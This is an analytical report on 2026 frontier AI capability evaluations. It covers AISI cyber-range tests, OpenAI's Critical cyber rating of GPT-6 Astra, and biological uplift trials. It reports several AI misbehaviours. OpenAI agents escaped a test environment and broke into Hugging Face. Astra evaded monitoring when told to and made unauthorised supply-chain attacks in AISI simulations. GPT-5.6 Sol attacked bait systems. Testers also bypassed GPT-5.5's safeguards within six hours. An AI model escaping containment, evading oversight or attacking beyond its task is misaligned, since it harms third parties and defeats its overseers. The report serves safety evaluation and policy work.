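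Completing the whole attack was a new ability, and even the lower success rate could be useful to an attacker. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. This assumes that the target's owner doesn't notice the failures. The simulated network had no active defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that the test couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

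### A second company at the same level

A single exceptional model could result from something peculiar to its developer, such as special training in hacking. GPT-5.5's results made this explanation much less likely. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

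GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete the 32-step attack. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts according to The Decoder's report of AISI's first results, and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's post in May. Both figures are close to the first Mythos checkpoint's three successes.

AISI concluded that hacking ability was emerging as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and programming. If so, any company that builds a better general model will probably also make it better at hacking, whether or not the company intends to. Holding back one model would also have a limited effect, because a competitor may reach the same level within weeks.

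This was good evidence that the higher level of ability was real and not confined to Anthropic. It was weaker evidence about the slope of the trend, because the two models came out at nearly the same time and so amount to a single point on the graph. A one-time, industry-wide improvement would have produced the same results.

### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to get around the shortage of hard tests by combining many of them. It already published the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that puts many benchmarks on one scale so that models can be compared over time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) adapts the method to about fifteen hacking tests and calls the result the Cyber-ECI.

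Scores on the index had risen along a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, then after seven months of progress they can complete tasks 2.8 times as long. This conversion is rough because the Cyber-ECI and AISI's time horizons are different scales.

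Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, while AISI's first tests had found them about equal. Epoch AI traced much of the disagreement to the two versions of Mythos Preview. Some early comparisons used the weaker version, while Project Glasswing's participants received the stronger one. The best models also already scored close to the maximum on several of the older tests, so even a much better model could score only slightly higher.

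The index doesn't fully confirm AISI's findings independently, because much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sources, including AISI's simulated networks. The intervals for the two models also overlap from three to five months. Still, the interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely above zero, and no reasonable reading of the index puts the model on trend.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

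The seven-month figure applies mostly to exploiting flaws, because most of the tests measure that. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it, while a defender mainly needs to find it first. It is much less clear whether Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws.

Epoch AI counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. It expected the numbers to keep growing because disclosure takes time. Several of Anthropic's partners praised Claude Mythos Preview, though they had received free use of it and so weren't neutral judges. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

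But Project Glasswing also led organisations to search much harder for flaws. If an older model would have found 3.6 times as many flaws with 3.6 times the effort, the rise in May would not be evidence that the new model is more skilled. Nobody has published a comparison of old and new models using the same budget on the same large body of real software.

Anthropic's own test comes closest, though it requires a model to both find a flaw and use it. The lowest level of success is crashing the program, which Mythos Preview did 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. That is a solid improvement, but not enough by itself to triple the number of flaws recorded worldwide.

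Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support the more modest view. Its code is among the most heavily checked, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was real, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Epoch AI takes this to mean that earlier AI tools could already find nearly everything Mythos Preview could. But curl may have had so few serious flaws left that even a far better model would have found little. The case is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview did not make well-checked software suddenly unsafe, but weaker evidence about how it compares with older models on ordinary software.

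The model may also have helped defenders by giving them more reliable reports. Epoch AI found that it was better than earlier models at judging how serious a flaw was and raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. Even curl's maintainers remarked on how few false alarms there were. People have to check an AI tool's reports, and their time is often scarcer than the tool's, so more reliable reports could let an organisation fix many more flaws even if the model found no more than its predecessors.

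### The case against alarm

Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated. Their best evidence was GPT-5.5, which was about as good as Mythos on many tests and available to anyone with a ChatGPT account, yet caused no catastrophe. Its safeguards don't fully explain this, since AISI's researchers took only six hours to find a way around all of them. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

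The security startup AISLE said that even small models that anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Others suspected a commercial motive for restricting the model. The Decoder mentioned the possibility that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers.

The sceptics were right that good AI hackers existed before April and that Anthropic had an interest in sounding impressive. AISLE's result is less damaging than it seems, because recognising a flaw someone else has found is easier than discovering it among millions of lines of code. The lack of a catastrophe after only a few weeks was also weak evidence. Criminals need time to adopt a new tool, and real networks often have defences that AISI's simulation lacked. In December, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported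 that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It did not identify the models the attackers used.

None of these objections explains away the jump in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were not just hype, and that if they became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. Software companies already race to issue repairs before attackers can exploit a flaw, and better AI gives them less time. Widespread access to these abilities would put this defence under great strain but not make it useless.

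No company can withdraw a model that anyone can download. In July AISI found that the best of these models were performing about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, freely available models would match it between August and November 2026, so the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders would last only months.

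### What later models showed

After April, progress at first seemed as if it might return to its old rate, as would be expected if April had been an isolated break. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which Epoch AI judged only modestly better than Mythos Preview. On one test of complete simulated attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

AISI had built a much harder simulated network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In the autumn, however, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. That model, which the next section discusses, came out about five months after Mythos Preview. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI thinks progress in 2026 outran its forecasts,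 even though it kept raising them throughout the year.

Those repeated revisions are the best evidence for a faster trend. After a single jump, a forecaster can raise the forecast once and then be roughly right. AISI raised its forecasts several times and still underestimated progress, so an isolated break in April is now unlikely.

The new slope is still unknown. AISI does not appear to have published a doubling time since February's 4.7 months, and one can't be calculated from a model's success on the harder network. A model either breaks in or doesn't, and AISI has not used its simulated networks to calculate time horizons. Epoch AI's approach has the same difficulty. In June it relied partly on the ExploitBench test because the best models still had room to improve on it. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%.

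British officials described the December result as both an acceleration and a step change. AISI wrote that progress since April was "striking" and that there was no evidence that "this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". The National Cyber Security Centre titled its advice *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). After a step change, an organisation can strengthen its defences once and then return to its usual schedule of repairs and reviews, while an acceleration requires a faster schedule. The evidence from 2026 favours the second approach, but reliably estimating how much faster the schedule should be would require new tasks long enough for the best models to fail some of them.

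## OpenAI's "Critical" threshold and GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was merely better at hacking than earlier models or created a new kind of danger. The company's safety rules, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), require much more of a model that creates a new kind of danger. The framework contains the clearest written version of this distinction.

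### High and Critical capability

The framework sets two capability thresholds at which OpenAI must apply stronger safeguards. High capability would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm" (vectors are routes to harm). Critical capability could plausibly create "a qualitatively new threat vector" for such harm, with "no ready precedent". Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

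OpenAI applies these thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It tracks a risk this closely only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the AI's ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could realistically reach the level defined above.
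4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no advanced AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The criteria exclude some serious problems. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The company moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because it can't fully study them outside a classified setting.

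"Net new" risk is marginal risk measured against a fixed baseline. The criterion applies to all tracked risks, including those that only reach High. A risk can be net new just because a poorer or less skilled attacker can now do what experts did before. The general definition of Critical also requires that the route to harm be unprecedented.

For each area, OpenAI turned the general definitions into thresholds it could test. The cybersecurity thresholds depend on zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them, and on hardened systems, which have extra protection against attack.

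| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General definition | Significantly increases existing routes to severe harm | Opens a qualitatively new route to severe harm |
| Threshold in cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out whole attacks on hardened targets with novel strategies, given only a goal |
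| Duties during development | Security controls, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour if OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Duties before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The same, in addition to safeguards during development |

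High and Critical are closer together in cybersecurity than the general definitions suggest. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes OpenAI's December 2025 description of High capability, which included models that can "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". Critical therefore differs mainly in how many systems a model can break into and how little help it needs.

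OpenAI has not changed these definitions since. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union. This document repeats the Critical threshold for cybersecurity almost word for word, as "Tier 3", but leaves out the general definition about qualitatively new threats. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The 2025 text therefore applied to Astra.

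### The evidence for a Critical rating

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of testing it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model did meet it. OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. Reuters noted in *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, published in The Straits Times, that the threshold had until then been theoretical.

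Some of the evidence came from standard tests, including ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra's perfect score may be inflated, because the model may have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for.

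Tests on real products were more relevant to the threshold. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools and a goal. They supervised it for safety but did not give it ideas or steer it away from dead ends, which people usually do when they use AI to hunt for flaws. After 29 hours, Astra could break out of the browser and run commands on the computer. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and used one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control, all within 12 hours.

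The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that used current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group, called Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one attack on a target that was not fully hardened. Astra found a zero-day in a common browser and used it to run its own code, but one of the browser's main protective layers was switched off for the test, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw.

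Seven challenges are too few to show that Astra can't do such work. If its true success rate on Elite challenges were 10%, it would fail all seven almost half the time. Irregular also grouped the challenges by expected difficulty, and its expectations were imperfect, since Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones. The results on avoiding detection are more telling, since Astra's success rate was 52%, about the same as its predecessor's 51%.

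The public evidence supports the Critical rating only in part. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI has described successes against only two hardened products. Both are widely used, so a flaw in either could expose a great many organisations. The plain-language version in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) refers to "many well-protected systems", omitting the words "critical" and "all severity levels". OpenAI withheld product names and technical details to avoid helping attackers, and its full evidence may be broader.

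Even so, Critical capability would have been hard to rule out from these results. According to its governance framework, OpenAI had already treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This policy is sensible when tests tend to underestimate what a model can do.

### AISI's hardest simulated network

Three months later, AISI's results strengthened the case. They relate to the other way to reach Critical, which is to plan and carry out a whole attack on a hardened target with a novel strategy. AISI had spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate zones for general business, administrators and researchers, with layers of protection between them. The security company SpecterOps helped build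 the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

AISI told the models only to obtain an administrator's credential from the research zone, and did not plant a route through the network. GPT-6 Astra obtained the credential in all 11 runs that it completed, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours in a typical run and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

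The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen original research of this kind in its earlier simulated networks. According to cursdeguvernare.ro, AISI saw this as support for OpenAI's Critical rating of both models.

The test conditions limit what anyone can conclude about real attacks:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with attacks.
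- The network had automated protection, but no security staff were watching it or responding.
- One built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details.

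The setup error matters most for the classification. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's admission that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got in. The results are therefore strong evidence about what Astra can do inside a hardened network but weak evidence about whether it can break into one, and a whole attack includes both. AISI plans to test the next version from both starting points.

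Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI did not test them with a skilled person directing them, and a larger budget or better supporting software might have improved their results. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' skill, but the test network had no security team, so a model that succeeded there every time could still set off an alarm in its first hour on a real network.

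### Whether the danger is new in kind

Skilled people were finding zero-days long before AI could. Stuxnet, the worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, used four. The Preparedness Framework describes novel attacks of this sort as "unpredictable and scarce", not as unprecedented. A model that finds zero-days and uses them to break into hardened systems is therefore doing what intelligence agencies and the best criminal groups have done for years.

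The argument that the danger is new depends on AI replacing human labour. Few people can find zero-days, and an attacker who has one usually saves it for a valuable target, so thousands of ordinary organisations are spared. If a model can do the work alone, the main limit becomes the price of computing. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost of $168, a thousand attacks like the one in AISI's test would cost $168,000 and need no more hackers than a single attack. No small criminal group could have bought a thousand such attacks in 2021, so the danger is net new.

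But OpenAI's description of High capability already covers this change. It concerns models that remove bottlenecks and increase "the volume of existing cyberattacks", and a shortage of skilled hackers is the most obvious bottleneck. Removing human labour therefore meets the general definition of Critical only if it makes possible a kind of attack that people could not carry out before.

At present, when criminals exploit a zero-day, the first victims or their security companies eventually notice, the software's maker issues a fix, and everyone else installs it. This defence would fail completely against an attacker who had a fresh zero-day for every target and hit hospitals, banks and power companies on the same day, because nobody would be left to warn. Such an attack would therefore be a new category of risk. Astra's results make it more plausible, but nobody has shown that any model can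 find enough flaws, in enough different systems, to carry it out.

The attacks the NCSC was seeing in late 2026 were far more ordinary. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's judgement that AI had made attacks faster, more numerous, more persistent and cheaper since September, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the attackers used leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems, and relied on automated tools originally developed by security testers. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, likewise argued in a speech that AI let people exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a new scale and pace, rather than creating new ways to attack (quoted in Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented'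 review*).

This is good evidence about the danger in November, but much weaker evidence about Astra. Many of the attackers used cheap models that anyone can download, or illegally resold access. They also had little reason to look for zero-days while leaked passwords still worked. And investigators are more likely to recognise a known weakness than an unknown one, so reports of real attacks will tend to understate how novel the attacks were.

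The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against taking AISI's test result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He advised organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days, take old systems offline if they can't protect them, and practise recovering from an attack. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new and argued that the necessary tools and standards already exist. But Engadget reports that the agency wants organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

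Astra has a new ability that comes close enough to the operational threshold to justify a Critical rating, but the public evidence does not show a threat without precedent. This gap between the rating and the evidence is partly deliberate. OpenAI needed a measurable substitute because nobody can test in a laboratory whether a danger has "no ready precedent". It also makes sense for the substitute to trigger early, because a false alarm delays a product by some weeks, while a missed danger of this size could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

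The substitute can also fail in the opposite direction. A model that never found a zero-day could attack a million badly protected organisations through leaked passwords, and together those attacks might do severe harm that no emergency service or insurer was prepared for. Under the cybersecurity thresholds as worded, that model would only be High. The definitions for biological weapons are more consistent with each other, because a model can reach Critical there by helping an expert create a novel threat.

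### What OpenAI halted

If a model reaches Critical, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework's appendix sets out such standards only for High. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but released Astra without doing so.

OpenAI's actions that summer were a response to both the test results and an accident. In the accident, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environment during a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

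| When | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face accident | Paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold but continued smaller ones |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run under new safety and security requirements |
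| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced hacking functions limited to a small group of testers |

OpenAI did not follow the instruction as written. Some development of Astra continued throughout August, and the largest run, for future versions of Astra, restarted four days before the formal rating. The two-week pause, the broadest of these measures, was a response to the accident and would presumably have happened regardless of Astra's rating.

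OpenAI can reasonably answer that the duty to halt ends once the necessary safeguards have been specified, and that nothing in the text requires the company to publish them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes many of the safeguards the company introduced. It isolated training systems from the internet and from one another, and monitored every use of Astra with tools. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false, they were expected to stop the activity. The monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. Work that met the new requirements went ahead, while a significant number of other projects were still on hold in mid-August. This approach fits the rule's purpose fairly well, but it is looser than the rule OpenAI wrote in 2025 because it halts individual projects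 instead of the model's development.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the safeguards were good enough. The framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticised that phrase in the standard for High as so vague that it would suit any level of danger. OpenAI's staff advise on whether a model passes, and its leadership decides, though the board can reverse a decision.

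The published results on misuse are encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters check what gets past the model. Four outside companies looked for ways around the whole system and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

The evidence about the model acting on its own is more mixed. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very difficult hacking tasks and left nearby systems open to attack as bait. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitoring when told to try. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra made unauthorised attacks through other organisations' software supply chains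 more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct because the two experiments tested different situations, but AISI's finding weakens the case that OpenAI had dealt with this risk before the release.

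## AI help with biological weapons: known threats and novel ones

OpenAI's High and Critical levels for hacking differ mainly in how much a model can do without help, while its levels for biology differ in whom the model can help and what it can help them make. A model reaches High in biology if it can help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic has two similar thresholds, called CB-1 and CB-2 (for "chemical and biological").

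| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat | Tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | CB-2: replaces the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon of that kind | Tools of 2023 |

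"Novice" doesn't mean just anyone. Both companies have in mind a person with some technical background, and Anthropic's example is an undergraduate science degree.

### Why companies separate known agents from novel ones

Governments have prepared for known agents. Doctors can learn to recognise them, laboratories can test for them, laws restrict who may keep them, and vaccines or treatments exist for some. Someone who makes a known agent with an AI model's help adds to a danger that these defences already address. Health officials might start with no test, vaccine or treatment for an agent nobody has seen before, so AI help with making such an agent fits the definition of a new category of risk. Anthropic's original wording for CB-2 referred to damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

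But defences against known agents also rely on very few people having both the skill to make them and the wish to use them. Suppose 10,000 people could make a certain agent, and one person in a million would want to use it. If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI gave the skill to 100 million people, the expected number would be 100. The agent and the vaccine would be unchanged, but a health service that can contain one outbreak might not be able to contain dozens at once.

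This objection is right in principle. Wide access for novices would remove a limit that nobody designed, much as autonomous weapons could remove the need for willing soldiers. OpenAI's framework partly reflects this, because a model also reaches Critical if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and make even a known, regulated agent with no human involved. Without full automation, however, a model would still be rated High no matter how many novices it enabled to make such an agent. How much this matters depends on whether models actually give novices that skill.

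### Measuring how much a model helps

An uplift trial tries to measure marginal risk by testing people. The organisers set the same task for two groups, one with an AI model and one with ordinary internet access. Experts score the results, preferably without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift.

The internet-only group is meant to show what people could do before they had AI, but those conditions are getting harder to recreate now that ordinary internet access includes it. In one trial, the organisers blocked AI models on the participants' laptops and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group still reported using them occasionally.

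Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial of this kind. Biologists with doctorates, but no experience of weapons or biodefence, had 16 hours over three days to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult but already published virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures per protocol notable. Anthropic used a version of the model without safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the model could do.

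| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Rough chance of no critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial, four days) | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 | 1% |
| Anthropic's level for a notable result | | 1.8 | 15% |

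Anthropic found the protocols written with Mythos Preview significantly better than those written by six other biologists who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one written with its predecessor.

The last column assumes that all 18 failures are equally likely and independent, which they surely are not. The improvement over Opus 4.6 added almost nothing to the immediate danger, because a protocol with four fatal errors is as useless as one with seven. But under the column's assumption, the chance of a flawless protocol rose about 27-fold, and it would rise another 20-fold if the average number of fatal errors fell to 1.8. Steady progress could therefore produce a sudden increase in complete successes, as with the 32-step network attack.

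The groups are too small for precise comparisons. Participants did worse on average with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because the earlier group had an extra day. A difference of 2.3 failures between two groups of about ten people is therefore only suggestive. The trial also used trained biologists, whereas CB-1 concerns people with much less training, who would presumably do worse.

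### Written plans and laboratory work

Other trials have found that models help novices a great deal with written work. AISI found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with people using only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet group succeeded, about 54% of the group with models would succeed.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them across eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that people weren't using them as effectively as they could. The biologists in Anthropic's trial also did no better than the model alone.

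Laboratory work produced a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and randomly gave 77 access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, using a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

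Four people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five people without it (6.6%). Completing all three was the main measure because failing any one would mean failing to make a virus, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account by Active Site, which ran the trial.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even ten successes against five would not have been statistically significant. The finer measures favoured the models:

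- In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance.
- More people with models reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.
- Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

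The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Models helped much more on paper because a grader can reward a correct description of a technique, while a participant has to carry it out by hand. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. The models also often got specific details wrong, so people who used them asked for materials sooner but chose the right ones about as often as everyone else. Over the eight weeks, people who had the models came to think they were less helpful, while people without them became surer that they would have helped.

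Written trials can also underestimate danger. A biologist who hands in a protocol with four fatal errors fails the test, but someone in a laboratory could notice that a step had failed, ask the model why, and try again. Neither written nor laboratory trials cover a whole attack. The laboratory trial provided equipment, materials and a safe place to work, which a real attacker would have to find without attracting attention.

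### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI had to act before anyone had this evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), including filters that block dangerous biological content and better security against theft of the model. Anthropic was uncertain whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold, as gentic.news notes, but applied the protections because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

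These decisions reversed the burden of proof. The companies applied safeguards when they lacked good evidence that a model was safe, without waiting for evidence that it was dangerous.

With hindsight, they were probably early. The laboratory trial tested leading models from both companies that summer and found no large benefit to novices. But Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, when newer models had already replaced the ones they tested. If a company waits for a laboratory trial before protecting a model, the model will usually be obsolete by the time it is protected. The trial also could not exclude a benefit of up to 2.6 times, which might have been enough to matter.

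Anthropic's decision to be cautious was sound, but its safeguards had a large gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and record-keeping for contractors' conversations. Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from its own teams. It acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its contractors before April 2026.

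It is still unclear whether later models have reached the lower threshold. Mythos Preview passed Anthropic's warning level on two long virology tasks and scored 0.57 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.22. But people using it in the protocol trial fell well short of the level for a notable result. Anthropic was still not confident either way, and said the same about Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 later in the year. It treats all three models as having CB-1 capability.

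Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the biological cases involved its Mythos or Fable models, so we can learn little from them about how much the most capable models would help with such misuse.

### Replacing a world-leading expert

For novel weapons, the answer depends even more on what the model's help is compared with. In April 2026, CB-2 covered any model that could "significantly help" a skilled team develop a novel weapon. Anthropic conceded that this wording, read literally, already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make scientists more productive in general. It meant help on the scale of constant access to a world-leading expert. It therefore asked over a dozen specialists to rate Mythos Preview from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning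 insights that few experts could provide. It would have treated a 4 from a third of them as a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model would save an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4.

By June, Anthropic had rewritten the threshold to require that a model replace scarce human experts. Mythos Preview offered scientists significant help with novel weapons compared with working without AI, but it fell short of a world-leading specialist.

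Mythos 5 came closer. In Anthropic's most informative exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without such a specialist beat every team that had one, which suggests that the model made up for their lack of specialist knowledge. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

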